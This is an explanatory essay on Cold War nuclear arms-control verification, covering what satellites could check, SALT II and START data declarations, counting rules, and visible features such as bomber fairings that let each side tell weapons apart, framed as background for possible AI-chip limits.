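# Cooperative measures that strengthen satellite monitoring: declared data, open displays and shared flight-test data

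## What can satellites verify without help, and what do they miss?

Cooperative measures, in arms control, are steps a state takes to make it easier for a rival to check from abroad whether the state is keeping an agreement. The fullest record comes from the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. In the decades after 1979, the two governments told each other how many weapons they held, made some weapons look different from above, opened garage roofs and rolled out bombers on request, numbered individual missiles and handed over recordings from test flights. These measures supplemented the spy satellites each side already had, which left some questions unanswered. Governments that wanted to limit AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, would face many of the same questions.

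Treaties refer to satellites as part of "national technical means of verification", a term that covers the satellites, radars and listening posts a state operates from outside the other side's territory. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that the negotiators never defined the term. The United States did not want to list its more sensitive equipment, and feared that anything left off a list would lose protection. The Soviet Union did not want to endorse American listening posts in third countries. Leaving the term undefined made room for new technology, but it also let either side refuse to recognise a method and treat it as ordinary spying.

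Satellites only monitor, meaning that they collect data. Specialists distinguish this from verification, which is judging what the data mean and what to do about them (Lowenthal, 1982, *The START Proposal*, a paper for the US Congress).

### How satellites took the place of inspectors

For most of the first twenty years of the nuclear age, American governments asked to send inspectors to the Soviet Union, and Soviet governments refused. According to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, Nikita Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he sounded like a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone.

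The Soviet Union at first called satellite photography illegal, as it had the flight of the American U-2 spy plane it shot down in 1960. In 1963 it dropped the objection and never officially explained why. SIPRI's best guess is that Soviet officials had seen how useful such satellites would be to them. It probably helped that no American president admitted to photographing Soviet territory from space until Jimmy Carter did so in 1978.

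President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that the United States was ready to place "maximum reliance" on national technical means, meaning it would no longer insist on inspectors to check some kinds of limits. The Arms Control Association thinks this was probably a key factor in bringing Moscow to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969.

### Why the early treaties counted launchers

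The talks dealt with strategic weapons, which can strike the other superpower's homeland from far away. These have three kinds of launcher. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land, either from a silo (a hardened shaft in the ground) or from a mobile launcher (a truck or train that carries and fires the missile). The 1979 SALT II text, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, classed a land-based launcher as an ICBM launcher if its missile could fly more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the continental parts of the two countries. For a submarine-launched missile, the launcher is the tube in the hull that holds it, and an American Ohio-class submarine has 24 tubes. A heavy bomber is itself a launcher. In 1979 the listed types were the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev.

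The agreements of 1972 and 1979 capped these kinds of launchers but not the total number of warheads, partly because of what a camera in orbit can record. By the 1970s one missile could carry several warheads, each with its own target, known as multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). Lowenthal lists three versions of the Soviet SS-18 missile, with one, eight and ten warheads, and he saw no sure way to tell how many a missile in its silo carried without physically inspecting it. Counting the missiles themselves was not much easier. An analyst watching a factory could see raw material arrive and shifts change, but could not identify the product until somebody moved it outdoors. Silos are easier to count because building one takes heavy digging in open country, and it then stays where it is.

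It is debatable how far the limits of verification explain the decision to count launchers. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, from 1986, treats them as the whole reason: the treaties counted launchers because nobody could verify warheads without the inspections that Moscow refused. Lowenthal says "in part", which seems more accurate. In 1972 the United States was ahead in warheads and in MIRV technology, and a Department of Defense history describes the higher Soviet launcher ceiling as a way of keeping the two arsenals roughly equivalent, so Washington may well have had its own reasons for not limiting warheads. Critics thought the result rather empty. One press essay, *Reflections The SALT Process*, remarked that a launcher is "a hole in the ground" and that it is warheads that kill people. SALT II partly met this objection with counting rules, which assign each weapon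 an agreed number of warheads whatever it actually carries.

### The bargain of 1972

SALT I ended in May 1972 with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze offensive launchers for five years. Both contain the same verification terms, which appear in Article V of the Interim Agreement. Each side uses its own national technical means, in keeping with international law. Each promises not to interfere with the other's, which rules out attacking or blinding a satellite that is checking the agreement, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, no earlier treaty had forbidden such interference.

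The pledge against concealment applies only to deliberate hiding that interferes with checking that particular agreement, so either side could go on camouflaging forces the agreement did not cover. A further sentence exempts "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could keep it. The American delegation evidently saw the problem, because on 20 May 1972 it stressed the importance of applying the article to submarines at their berths or fitting out. This was a unilateral statement and did not bind Moscow.

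The United States and the Soviet Union took doubts about compliance to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, told senators that it had held 15 sessions and was holding another. American questions began when intelligence agencies noticed that something possibly questionable had happened or might have happened. The two sides then discussed it.

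### What the satellites did well

Satellites worked well within these terms, largely because the negotiators had written limits that satellites could check. Under Article I neither side could start building more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, so a single new excavation in a missile field would have been a violation, and satellites could detect it without counting every launcher. A modernised silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The agreement did cap submarine numbers, at 44 modern boats with 710 missile tubes for the United States and 62 with 950 for the Soviet Union, but submarines could be counted because they are large, few and built in known yards.

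Scrapping launchers also left visible marks. Lowenthal writes that crews generally destroyed a silo by cutting its cables and power, blowing it up and filling the hole with dirt. For a submarine, they could cut out the section with the missile tubes and weld the rest of the hull back together.

Milburn and Watman (1979), in *SALT II: Verification*, a paper written for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, judged satellites best suited to verifying numerical limits. They credited the newest American cameras with a resolution of between six inches and a foot from a hundred miles up, though haze and turbulence reduced this. Infrared sensors worked at night, with images about ten times coarser, and radar worked through cloud. They also argued that a state fielding a new weapon in secret would have to hide its development, testing, production and deployment. If the other side had only an even chance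 of noticing each stage, the chance of hiding all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06.

The calculation slightly overstates what satellites can detect because it assumes that the four chances are independent, and a state that is good at hiding one stage is probably good at hiding the next. It also fits new weapons better than old ones. Extra copies of an existing missile need no new development or test flights, which leaves two stages to hide, and the same calculation then gives 0.25.

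Satellites have improved greatly, and private firms now sell the kind of images that only governments once had. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, say that analysts can now count silos, mobile launchers in their garrisons, submarines in port and bombers on their bases. They consider large-scale silo building nearly impossible to conceal.

Mobile missiles were a problem from the beginning. The United States wanted to ban them in 1972 but dropped the proposal to get the agreement signed. It said it would still consider any deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

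### What the satellites missed

Even good pictures left five gaps, and each called forth a cooperative measure.

- The 1972 freeze had no agreed starting number for silos, and SALT II supplied the missing figures through an agreed data base, a list of weapons by category that both sides declared and undertook to keep up to date.
- Some weapons under a limit looked like others outside it, so negotiators turned to functionally related observable differences, visible features that show whether a weapon can do a particular job.
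- A mobile launcher in a garage is invisible to a camera overhead, which is why later treaties provided for open displays, with the weapons in the open or under opened roofs for a set time.
- One missile looks just like the next of its type, and an analyst with two photographs cannot tell whether they show one missile or two unless each carries a unique identifier, a permanent number that follows it through its life.
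- No photograph shows how much weight a missile can throw, and for that the two sides came to share telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight.

Strictly, a cooperative measure is anything short of admitting inspectors that the monitored state does to make the other side's remote monitoring work better. But SIPRI complains that the phrase is often a euphemism for on-site inspection, a visit by the other side's officials to a declared or suspect place. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* also counts inspections as cooperative measures. The SALT II negotiators already expected to need more than satellites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an American research group, their joint principles for a third round of talks allowed for cooperative measures to back up national technical means.

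SALT I and SALT II had no on-site inspections, although Morić and Korda write that both agreements "included provisions for short-notice inspections of declared facilities". The verification articles of both texts mention only national technical means, and the Arms Control Association records that the two sides negotiated both agreements without resorting to inspections. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, also describe both as relying exclusively on national technical means. Morić and Korda want a new agreement that satellites can check without inspectors, so their error leads them to understate how good a precedent SALT is.

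The treaties, in order:

- 1972: SALT I. President Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed both documents in Moscow on 26 May.
- 1979: SALT II. Carter and Brezhnev signed it on 18 June, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate, and the United States never ratified it. Both governments broadly observed it until May 1986, when President Ronald Reagan, who had accused Moscow of violations, stopped treating its limits as a standard for American forces.
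- 1987: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December. It abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and brought in on-site inspections.
- 1991: the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). It took effect in 1994 and expired on 5 December 2009.
- 2011: New START, in force from 5 February. It expired in February 2026, and in April of that year Mayhew and colleagues found nothing in its place.

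## What did each side declare, and how was a declaration tested?

The Soviet Union accepted the 1972 freeze on silo building without stating how many silos it had. But on 18 June 1979, the day Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna, the heads of the two delegations signed a short memorandum stating how many launchers and bombers each country had held on 1 November 1978.

Soviet officials kept military matters from one another as well as from foreigners. In a conference transcript at the National Security Archive, a former Soviet diplomat recalls that neither he nor the top ambassadors knew anything about their country's military doctrine except the claim that it was always defensive. Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation by the end of the talks, described similar reserve in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. He said the Americans had tried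 to set up separate panels on verification and definitions, but the Soviet side would not take part, so the drafting group took up both subjects.

Moscow probably had reasons besides habit for holding back. Washington already published a good deal about its own forces, so Moscow had less to learn from an exchange. The other side might also be able to prove a signed figure wrong. But American satellites had been photographing Soviet silos and submarine yards for years, so the Soviet totals can hardly have surprised Washington.

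### The figures of 1979

The table combines the agreed memorandum with the separate statements that each side made for the day of signing. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1979) reproduces both. The bottom row totals the launchers and bombers that counted towards the treaty's overall ceiling.

| | US, 1 Nov 1978 | USSR, 1 Nov 1978 | US, 18 June 1979 | USSR, 18 June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
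| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| ICBM launchers for MIRVed missiles | 550 | 576 | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 950 | 656 | 950 |
| Submarine launchers for MIRVed missiles | 496 | 128 | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 | 573 | 156 |
| Heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total under the ceiling | 2,284 | 2,504 | 2,283 | 2,504 |

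The ceiling was to be 2,400 launchers and bombers when the treaty took effect and 2,250 from 1981. Each side's declared total therefore determined how many it would have to scrap. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap 104 at once and another 150 by the end of 1981, and the United States would have had to scrap 33.

Soviet launchers for MIRVed ICBMs also rose by 32 in seven and a half months, while the total number of ICBM launchers stayed at 1,398, so crews must have been refitting existing silos. American analysts could compare that increase with the conversions they had seen in satellite images.

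Both governments agreed to the whole of the November table, so the United States accepted the Soviet figures in it, which it would hardly have done if its satellites had contradicted them. The June figures were each side's own statement. The two governments also promised to update the agreed table when the treaty took effect and to maintain it, category by category, in the Standing Consultative Commission. The treaty never took effect, so neither obligation ever applied.

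The list omitted the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that worried the Americans but that Moscow did not accept as a heavy bomber. Brezhnev instead confirmed to Carter at the summit that Soviet factories would build no more than 30 a year, and Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of such commitments. A promised production rate is harder to check than a declared stock, because an analyst who wants to know whether 30 or 40 new aircraft have appeared has to know how many there were to begin with. The memorandum gave no Backfire figure.

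### Agreeing on what to count

Two governments must agree on what to count before they can agree on a number. Article VI of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* covered weapons that were stored, mothballed or under repair, so a B-52 that had not flown for years counted the same as one on alert. A submarine's missile tubes counted once the boat began sea trials.

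The National Academies' *Appendix B* prints the rulings on other cases beneath the articles they explain. The negotiators did not count 177 American launchers for the Atlas and Titan I, early ICBMs, because they were out of service and partly dismantled. Counting them would have brought the American total for November 1978 to 2,461, over the ceiling. The Soviet Union agreed, with no obvious concession in return, that every ICBM launcher around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk would count as a launcher for MIRVed missiles, evidently because American analysts could not be sure from above which silos held which missile. It also promised to alter 31 Myasishchev aircraft that it used as tankers, so that anyone could see they were unable to serve as heavy bombers.

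The two sides also had to match their names for weapons. Americans called one missile the SS-18 and the Soviets called it the RS-20, and the agreed notes list both names for it, for the other MIRVed missiles and for the bombers. Otherwise, the two governments could agree on a figure for a weapon and mean different things by it.

### What a signed number changes

Before the memorandum, American analysts estimated the number of Soviet launchers, allowing for any the satellites had missed. If a new photograph showed one more launcher, they raised the estimate by one. Once Moscow had signed a declaration of 1,398 launchers, the same photograph would have been evidence against that declaration, and American officials could have taken it to the Standing Consultative Commission.

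A declaration makes the monitor's work easier because one contradiction is enough to show that it is false. Suppose a state keeps 20 undeclared launchers, and a satellite has a 5 per cent chance each year of catching each one in the open. If the chances are independent, the chance of catching at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Without a declaration, one sighting would give the monitor almost no information about the other 19 launchers or about whether anybody had cheated. The 64 per cent is optimistic because the chances may not be independent. If the state hid all 20 launchers in one tunnel and never moved them, the figure would fall towards 5 per cent.

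Hiding weapons in this way is also expensive. The Congressional Research Service points out that a cheating state would have to build new facilities or alter old ones to conceal its activity, and might have less confidence in the weapons as a result. Generals would not want to rely on a missile that crews could never take out for an exercise.

The SALT II list allowed only a partial test because it gave totals without locations. An analyst could not identify any single launcher as undeclared, so proving the Soviet figure wrong meant finding more than 1,398 launchers across the whole Soviet Union. That was feasible for silos but would have been nearly impossible for mobile launchers. The table shows no mobile launchers on either side, since in both columns the memorandum's entry for fixed ICBM launchers equals its entry for all ICBM launchers.

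### What START added

According to *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from the Russian Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, the 1987 INF Treaty was the first to provide for an exchange of full and detailed data on the weapons it covered. START extended this exchange to strategic forces in 1991, and its text, in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, goes well beyond a table of totals.

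The START database, in a Memorandum of Understanding attached to the treaty, lists the numbers and types of weapons at each facility. The memorandum also includes photographs of the weapons and technical data for each type. The other side could check the technical data at exhibitions, where the owner displayed the missile or bomber for measurement. Under a separate agreement, the two governments exchanged geographic coordinates and site diagrams, which they kept from the public. Each side had to report changes as they happened and supply updated data at regular intervals. The two sides sent these reports through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices in the two capitals, and the receiving centre had an hour to acknowledge each one.

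The negotiators also settled when a new weapon began to count, and they chose moments that a satellite might catch. An ICBM counted from the time it first left its factory, and a bomber from the time workers first brought the airframe out of the building, when a satellite could identify them. A submarine's tubes counted from the launch of the hull, whereas SALT II had counted them from sea trials, which come later. A silo counted when digging and concrete pouring were finished, or twelve months after digging began if that came sooner. An analyst who saw the first excavation therefore knew the latest date by which the silo had to appear in the other side's figures.

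Each deployed launcher counted as containing a missile, even if it was empty. If a crew removed a missile from its silo for repair without replacing it, the silo still counted as full. Maintenance therefore did not change the declared total, and monitors could test it by counting silos, without seeing inside them.

### Checking one missile base

The entry for a hypothetical RS-12M base might list 27 launchers, nine in each of three compounds. The RS-12M was the truck-carried Soviet ICBM that Americans called the SS-25. Under the treaty, each compound is a "restricted area", which may cover no more than five square kilometres and hold no more than ten launchers, all for one type of missile.

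Analysts begin with the coordinates and the site diagram, which show each compound's location and boundary. They can then measure whether the compound covers no more than five square kilometres, and they know which buildings the other side has declared.

The next check is to count the garages in a compound. Under START, a compound's fixed structures must not be able to hold more launchers than the data base specifies for it, so a compound listed with nine launchers may have room for only nine. A tenth garage would violate the treaty even if it were empty. This rule makes monitoring much easier because satellites can photograph garages but not the launchers inside them.

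The launchers are harder to count. If a satellite photographs six in the open, a declared figure of nine could still be correct, because the other three may be indoors or away on exercise. Ten together in one compound would need an explanation. The declared figure therefore has to be at least the largest number analysts have ever seen there at once, and no more than the garages can hold.

They also have to allow for spares. The base's maintenance facility could hold two non-deployed launchers and two non-deployed missiles of the type, which crews had to store apart from each other. A count of 29 launchers across the whole base would therefore be consistent with a declaration of 27, but a count of 30 would not.

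Outside the compounds, launchers could move within a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, a little smaller than England. START barred the owner from putting factories, stores or repair shops for that type of missile inside this area or within 100 kilometres of it. If missile canisters turned up at an unlisted warehouse near the base, analysts would therefore not need to work out how many were inside, because none should have been there.

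Finally, analysts compare the entry with the previous one. If the count has dropped from 27 launchers to 18, the missing nine should have been added to another base's entry or arrived at a site listed for destroying them, and the declaring side should have sent matching notices. To hide one launcher, the owner therefore has to falsify several entries and keep them consistent with each other and with satellite photographs.

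Analysts could not verify a declaration from satellite images alone, and START also gave each side the right to send inspectors to confirm the numbers declared for a facility. Like the analysts, the inspectors needed a declared entry to check against.

### Declarations that satellites cannot disprove

Satellites cannot detect a false figure if the truth would look the same from above, and warhead numbers are the clearest case. START assigned each existing type of missile the number of warheads given in the data base, and it let each side lower that number for a few types, by up to 1,250 warheads in all. If a government declared that it had cut a missile from eight warheads to four but left all eight in place, photographs would not show the difference. START therefore let inspectors check the number of warheads.

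Missiles in storage are similarly hard to verify. START allowed each side up to 250 spare missiles for its mobile launchers. A satellite can confirm that a declared storehouse exists and is no bigger than its diagram shows, but it cannot see through the roof to tell whether a building declared to hold 30 missiles actually holds 40.

By agreement, some warhead numbers declared under START understated what bombers could carry. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty allowed a bomber to be equipped for as many as 20 such missiles. The 150 therefore counted as 1,500 warheads but might have carried 3,000. Soviet bombers of this kind counted as eight warheads each and could be equipped for up to 16 missiles. Both governments knew this, but anyone who reads the START totals as a count of real weapons will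 be misled.

The hardest problem was a stock of missiles that had never been declared. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States was not certain how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had produced before START took effect, and feared that some might be hidden and left out of the count. Nothing in the treaty could fully remove that doubt. An ICBM became subject to the limits when it left the factory, which works well for missiles built after both sides have begun watching, but a missile that had left some years earlier would enter the data base only if Moscow declared it. START allowed inspections of suspect sites, but their purpose was to confirm that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles, not to find finished ones in hiding.

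By 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service, the United States was far less worried about hidden Russian missiles because it had counted and monitored the country's missiles for 15 years. The service adds that any missile concealed before START would by then be ageing and probably short of maintenance, though this reason has less to do with verification.

### A treaty without a list

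The 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, had no shared database for the numbers each side declared. The United States and Russia agreed to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012, but did not agree on a definition of such a warhead. According to the Congressional Research Service, each side declared the number it wanted to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure.

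START had rules for counting awkward cases, such as a missile removed from its silo for repair. The Moscow Treaty had none, so two honest governments could have counted the same force differently. Even perfect photographs would not have shown a monitor which weapons to count.

The administration of George W. Bush argued that the new treaty needed no checks of its own because START's would continue. Those checks produced a great deal of information about missiles and bombers, but they tested the warhead numbers that START assigned, not the numbers that the new treaty limited. START was also due to expire in December 2009, three years before the only day on which the 2,200 limit applied.

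Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, told senators that neither side had an interest in evading a treaty that merely wrote down reductions both had already announced. He may well have been right about the incentives, and the Congressional Research Service notes that most analysts expected Russian forces to shrink with or without a treaty. If so, each government learned little from the declared numbers. When START lapsed, both sides kept the data they had collected, which stayed useful as long as the same weapons remained in service. They had no agreed database in force again until February 2011, when New START took effect and numbers, types and locations were listed once more.

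## How were weapons built so that satellites could tell them apart?

To check a declared figure, an analyst has to know which weapons in a photograph count toward it. This was difficult with bombers, because a B-52 that carried nuclear cruise missiles (small pilotless aircraft that fly to their targets) looked much like one that carried only bombs, yet SALT II put them under different limits. Article V of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* allowed each side a combined total of 1,320 launchers for MIRVed missiles and bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. In June 1979 the United States declared 1,046 launchers for MIRVed missiles and 573 heavy bombers. If all the bombers had counted as cruise-missile carriers, the total would have been 1,619, about 300 over the limit.

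The negotiators started by assuming that if one aircraft of a type could do something, every aircraft of that type could. An owner who wanted an exception had to make the aircraft look different.

### Function and appearance

Under the agreed statements that accompany *SALT II*, every B-52, B-1, Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev counted as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences". These are visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can do a heavy bomber's job or, for the narrower limits, whether it can launch long-range cruise missiles or ballistic missiles. Each side had to be able to verify the other's differences by national technical means, and either government could take cooperative measures to make this easier.

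Cheating is harder when the feature that distinguishes a weapon also affects what it can do. A ground crew can copy a painted mark or cover it in a night. An aircraft whose bomb bay has been removed must go back to a workshop before it can drop bombs again, and the other side may notice. But a bomb bay is in the aircraft's belly, where an overhead camera cannot easily see it. The features that reveal most about function are often hard to photograph, and those that are easy to see may have nothing to do with function.

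Under SALT II, an aircraft of a heavy bomber type needed a functional difference to be left out of the heavy bomber count. But a B-52, B-1, Tupolev-95 or Myasishchev needed only "externally observable differences", which could be cosmetic, to stay out of the cruise-missile total. This weaker requirement is understandable, because a B-52 can carry many kinds of weapon, and it is hard to think of a visible change that would stop it carrying cruise missiles and still leave it a useful bomber. Less was also at stake, because the aircraft counted towards the overall ceiling of 2,400 either way.

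The US Air Force built rounded fairings where the wing meets the fuselage on the B-52Gs that it armed with cruise missiles, so that the wing's outline looked different from above. The fairings did not help the aircraft launch missiles. They marked the bombers that the United States acknowledged as cruise missile carriers, but they could not show that a B-52G without them carried no cruise missiles.

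The Soviet Union had aircraft that looked like bombers but did other work. It promised to alter its 31 Myasishchev tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force, so the alteration never fell due. The agreed statements do not specify what the alteration would have been. Moscow did not have to alter the Tupolev-142, a version of the Tupolev-95 that hunted submarines, because the two sides agreed to regard it, in its existing configuration, as a different type of aircraft. They added that this set no precedent for future aircraft, presumably because the Americans did not want other bomber look-alikes to be exempted in the same way.

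### The Backfire

Visible differences were useful only when the two governments agreed on what an aircraft could do, and they never agreed about the Backfire, the Soviet Tupolev-22M. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a study written in 1979–80 by Croker, then an American air force colonel, traces the dispute to 1973, when the Pentagon's representative at the talks tried to have the new aircraft discussed as a heavy bomber. In early 1975 the American draft treaty included it, but the Soviet draft did not. By May the argument in the American delegation's working group on definitions was so bitter that the chief negotiator told his delegation to stop trying to define a heavy bomber.

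The dispute was mainly about the Backfire's range. Analysts could measure the bomber's length and wingspan from photographs, but they had to estimate its range, which depends on its engines, fuel, load, altitude and speed. Studies lasting several years found that it could just about reach the United States without refuelling on a high-altitude, one-way flight that ended in a third country. The CIA estimated a substantially shorter range than the Defense Intelligence Agency did.

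The Backfire also had a probe for refuelling in flight. Removing it could have served as a functionally related difference, since a bomber without a probe cannot refuel on the way. It would not have answered the American argument, though, because the first American estimates covered only unrefuelled flights. The United States depended heavily on its own tankers and wanted to keep them out of the talks.

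American officials agreed that the Soviet Union was sending Backfires in roughly equal numbers to its long-range air force and its navy, mainly for attacks around the edges of the Soviet Union. Officials in the defense secretary's office thought the aircraft either "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted to count it because it could reach the United States. They had a point if ability is the test, but SALT II's definition covered future bombers that could do a heavy bomber's job "in a manner similar or superior" to the existing ones, and a one-way flight to a third country hardly meets that standard.

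Washington also had a practical reason to give way, since if the Backfire counted, Moscow would insist on counting American aircraft based in Europe, which could reach Soviet territory. The two sides relied instead on the Soviet assurances about range and production, but it was hard to establish exactly what Moscow had promised. Brezhnev gave the figure of 30 a year only after his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had refused to confirm it. In August 1979 the White House told senators that any significant increase in the bomber's range or payload would be inconsistent with the assurances. Moscow replied that American interpretations did not bind it.

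Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, had already doubted whether the United States could verify a ban on such improvements. He was probably right, because the Pentagon thought one way to extend the Backfire's range was to put a fuel tank in its weapons bay, where satellites would not see it.

### Counting missiles by type

The negotiators had even less to look at with missiles, so they relied on flight tests, which each side could follow from a distance. Once a government had tested a missile with two or more independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, as did every launcher of a type that had held or fired one. The Soviet Union had tested the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 both with a single warhead and with several, so a silo holding the single-warhead version still counted as MIRVed.

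The rule deliberately overcounts so that an analyst has to identify only the type of each silo, not the missile inside it. It also means that a small violation can bring a large penalty. If an American satellite had photographed a Soviet crew putting one MIRVed missile into a silo of a type declared as non-MIRVed, every silo of that type would have counted as MIRVed. That could have used up the Soviet Union's remaining allowance of 212 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, since SALT II allowed 820 and it had declared 608.

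START kept counting by type, and the US State Department text includes rules against some ways of evading the count. Each side had to attribute to a new type of missile at least the largest number of warheads that type had carried in a test. A government might have tried to keep that number low by having the missile perform the manoeuvre for releasing a warhead without releasing one, so START counted each such manoeuvre as a warhead.

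A government might also have tested a large missile with a single warhead and added others later. The negotiators therefore set a minimum warhead count for new single-warhead missiles, based on throw-weight, the mass that a missile can deliver beyond its boosting stages. The minimum was 40 per cent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest tested warhead, rounded down. For a missile with a throw-weight of 3,000 kilograms and a lightest tested warhead of 250 kilograms, this gives 1,200 ÷ 250 = 4.8, so the missile would count as carrying at least four warheads even if it had never flown with more than one. The same minimum applied to new missiles that reused an existing multiple-warhead front section.

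### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

Counting by type was most awkward at two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. According to an American intelligence estimate published by The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, the two fields had 120 launchers for the older SS-11 missile in October 1972. The estimate suggested that the missiles might be meant for targets in Europe, although they could also reach the United States.

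Four years later the number had grown to 180 launchers at the two fields, according to *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, a 1976 note to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. All were of the type that Americans associated with the SS-19, which could carry MIRVs. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others SS-11s, but there was no hard evidence of the mix.

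At the talks in Geneva, Soviet negotiators had just agreed to count all other SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers as MIRVed. They wanted an exception for these two fields because, they said, the launchers there held more non-MIRVed missiles than MIRVed ones. The concession surprised Kissinger's adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who had expected Moscow to withhold it while arguing with Washington over cruise missiles.

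The Soviet claim may well have been true, but American analysts had no way to check what was inside 180 identical silos. Accepting it would also have given either side a reason to build more silos that looked alike. The final text counted all the launchers at both fields as MIRVed. If over half of them still held SS-11s in 1979, at least 91 of the 608 launchers in the Soviet total, or about 15 per cent, had no MIRVed missile inside. Moscow could accept the overcount because its total was still well below the limit of 820, but the overcount would have mattered more as the total approached that limit.

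To prevent a repeat, the agreed statements also required any launcher that either side built or converted for MIRVed missiles after the treaty took effect to differ visibly from launchers for other missiles. The same rule applied to submarines. The statements exempted building and conversion programmes already under way when the treaty was signed, so much existing work could have continued unchanged.

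START faced a similar problem within a single type of missile once a side had lowered the number of warheads attributed to some of its missiles. The treaty therefore banned keeping ICBMs of the same type but with different warhead numbers at the same base, so an analyst who knew the base knew which number to apply. If the reduction was more than two warheads, the side also had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one, a functional change that satellites could not see.

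### Showing the other side what to look for

START made it much more important to tell bombers apart, because it counted a B-52 equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads and one equipped only for other nuclear weapons as one. If the United States had passed off 100 cruise-missile carriers as the other type, it would have hidden 900 warheads, 15 per cent of the 6,000 that the treaty allowed.

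The treaty sorted each type of heavy bomber into up to five groups: aircraft for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, aircraft for other nuclear weapons, aircraft for non-nuclear weapons, trainers, and former bombers that now did other work. Aircraft in one group had to be distinguishable from those in the others. If a bomber type had ever launched a long-range nuclear cruise missile in a test, every aircraft of that type counted as a carrier of such missiles unless it was visibly different and not equipped for them. Similarly, a new long-range air-launched cruise missile counted as nuclear unless it was non-nuclear and the other side could tell it apart from the nuclear ones.

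START required each government to hold distinguishability exhibitions, where the other side's inspectors could examine an example of each variant instead of relying on a written description of the differences. For the cruise-missile carriers, the owner had to demonstrate the largest number of missiles the aircraft was equipped to carry. For the other groups, it had to show how each differed from the carriers and from one another. The inspectors could then link a feature that satellites might see to equipment hidden inside the aircraft, and analysts could look for that feature across the fleet.

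Exhibiting one aircraft cannot prove that the others are like it, so START also required baseline exhibitions of every non-nuclear bomber, trainer and former bomber listed in the first data exchange. Inspectors could then confirm that each one had been converted properly. A bomber converted later moved to its new group only after the other side inspected it, or after 20 days if the other side did not. These exhibitions went beyond cooperative measures in the strict sense because inspectors attended them.

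START also required each side to base cruise-missile carriers, other nuclear bombers and non-nuclear bombers separately, and to keep nuclear weapons stores at least 100 kilometres from any base for non-nuclear bombers. If a satellite photographed a bomber with the features of a cruise-missile carrier at a non-nuclear base, an analyst would have had reason to question it.

The same approach applied to mobile missiles. A launcher for a new type of ICBM had to look different from existing launchers, both with and without its missile, and a training launcher had to differ visibly from a real one. The Soviet SS-24 raised a more unusual problem because it travelled on railcars, and railway yards normally contain other railcars. When a government closed a rail garrison, the treaty's term for a base for missile trains, it could leave only cars that differed from missile cars in length, width or height.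 A satellite can measure all three, height usually from the shadow. The owner therefore had to alter or remove harmless cars that could be mistaken for missile cars. This is easy with a few freight cars, but it would be a heavy burden if the harmless objects were numerous or expensive.

### Small and reversible changes

By the time of New START, the mark that distinguished a nuclear-capable B-52H had shrunk to a small fin on each side of the rear fuselage, which bombers converted to conventional use lack. *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, from The War Zone, reports that the treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and counted each nuclear-capable bomber as one warhead. The United States could therefore reduce its total by making some bombers unable to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear-Capable B-52H Stratofortress Bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024)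 reports that every B-52H was nuclear-capable before 2015, and that since 2017 the active fleet has consisted of 46 nuclear-capable aircraft and about 30 that carry only conventional weapons.

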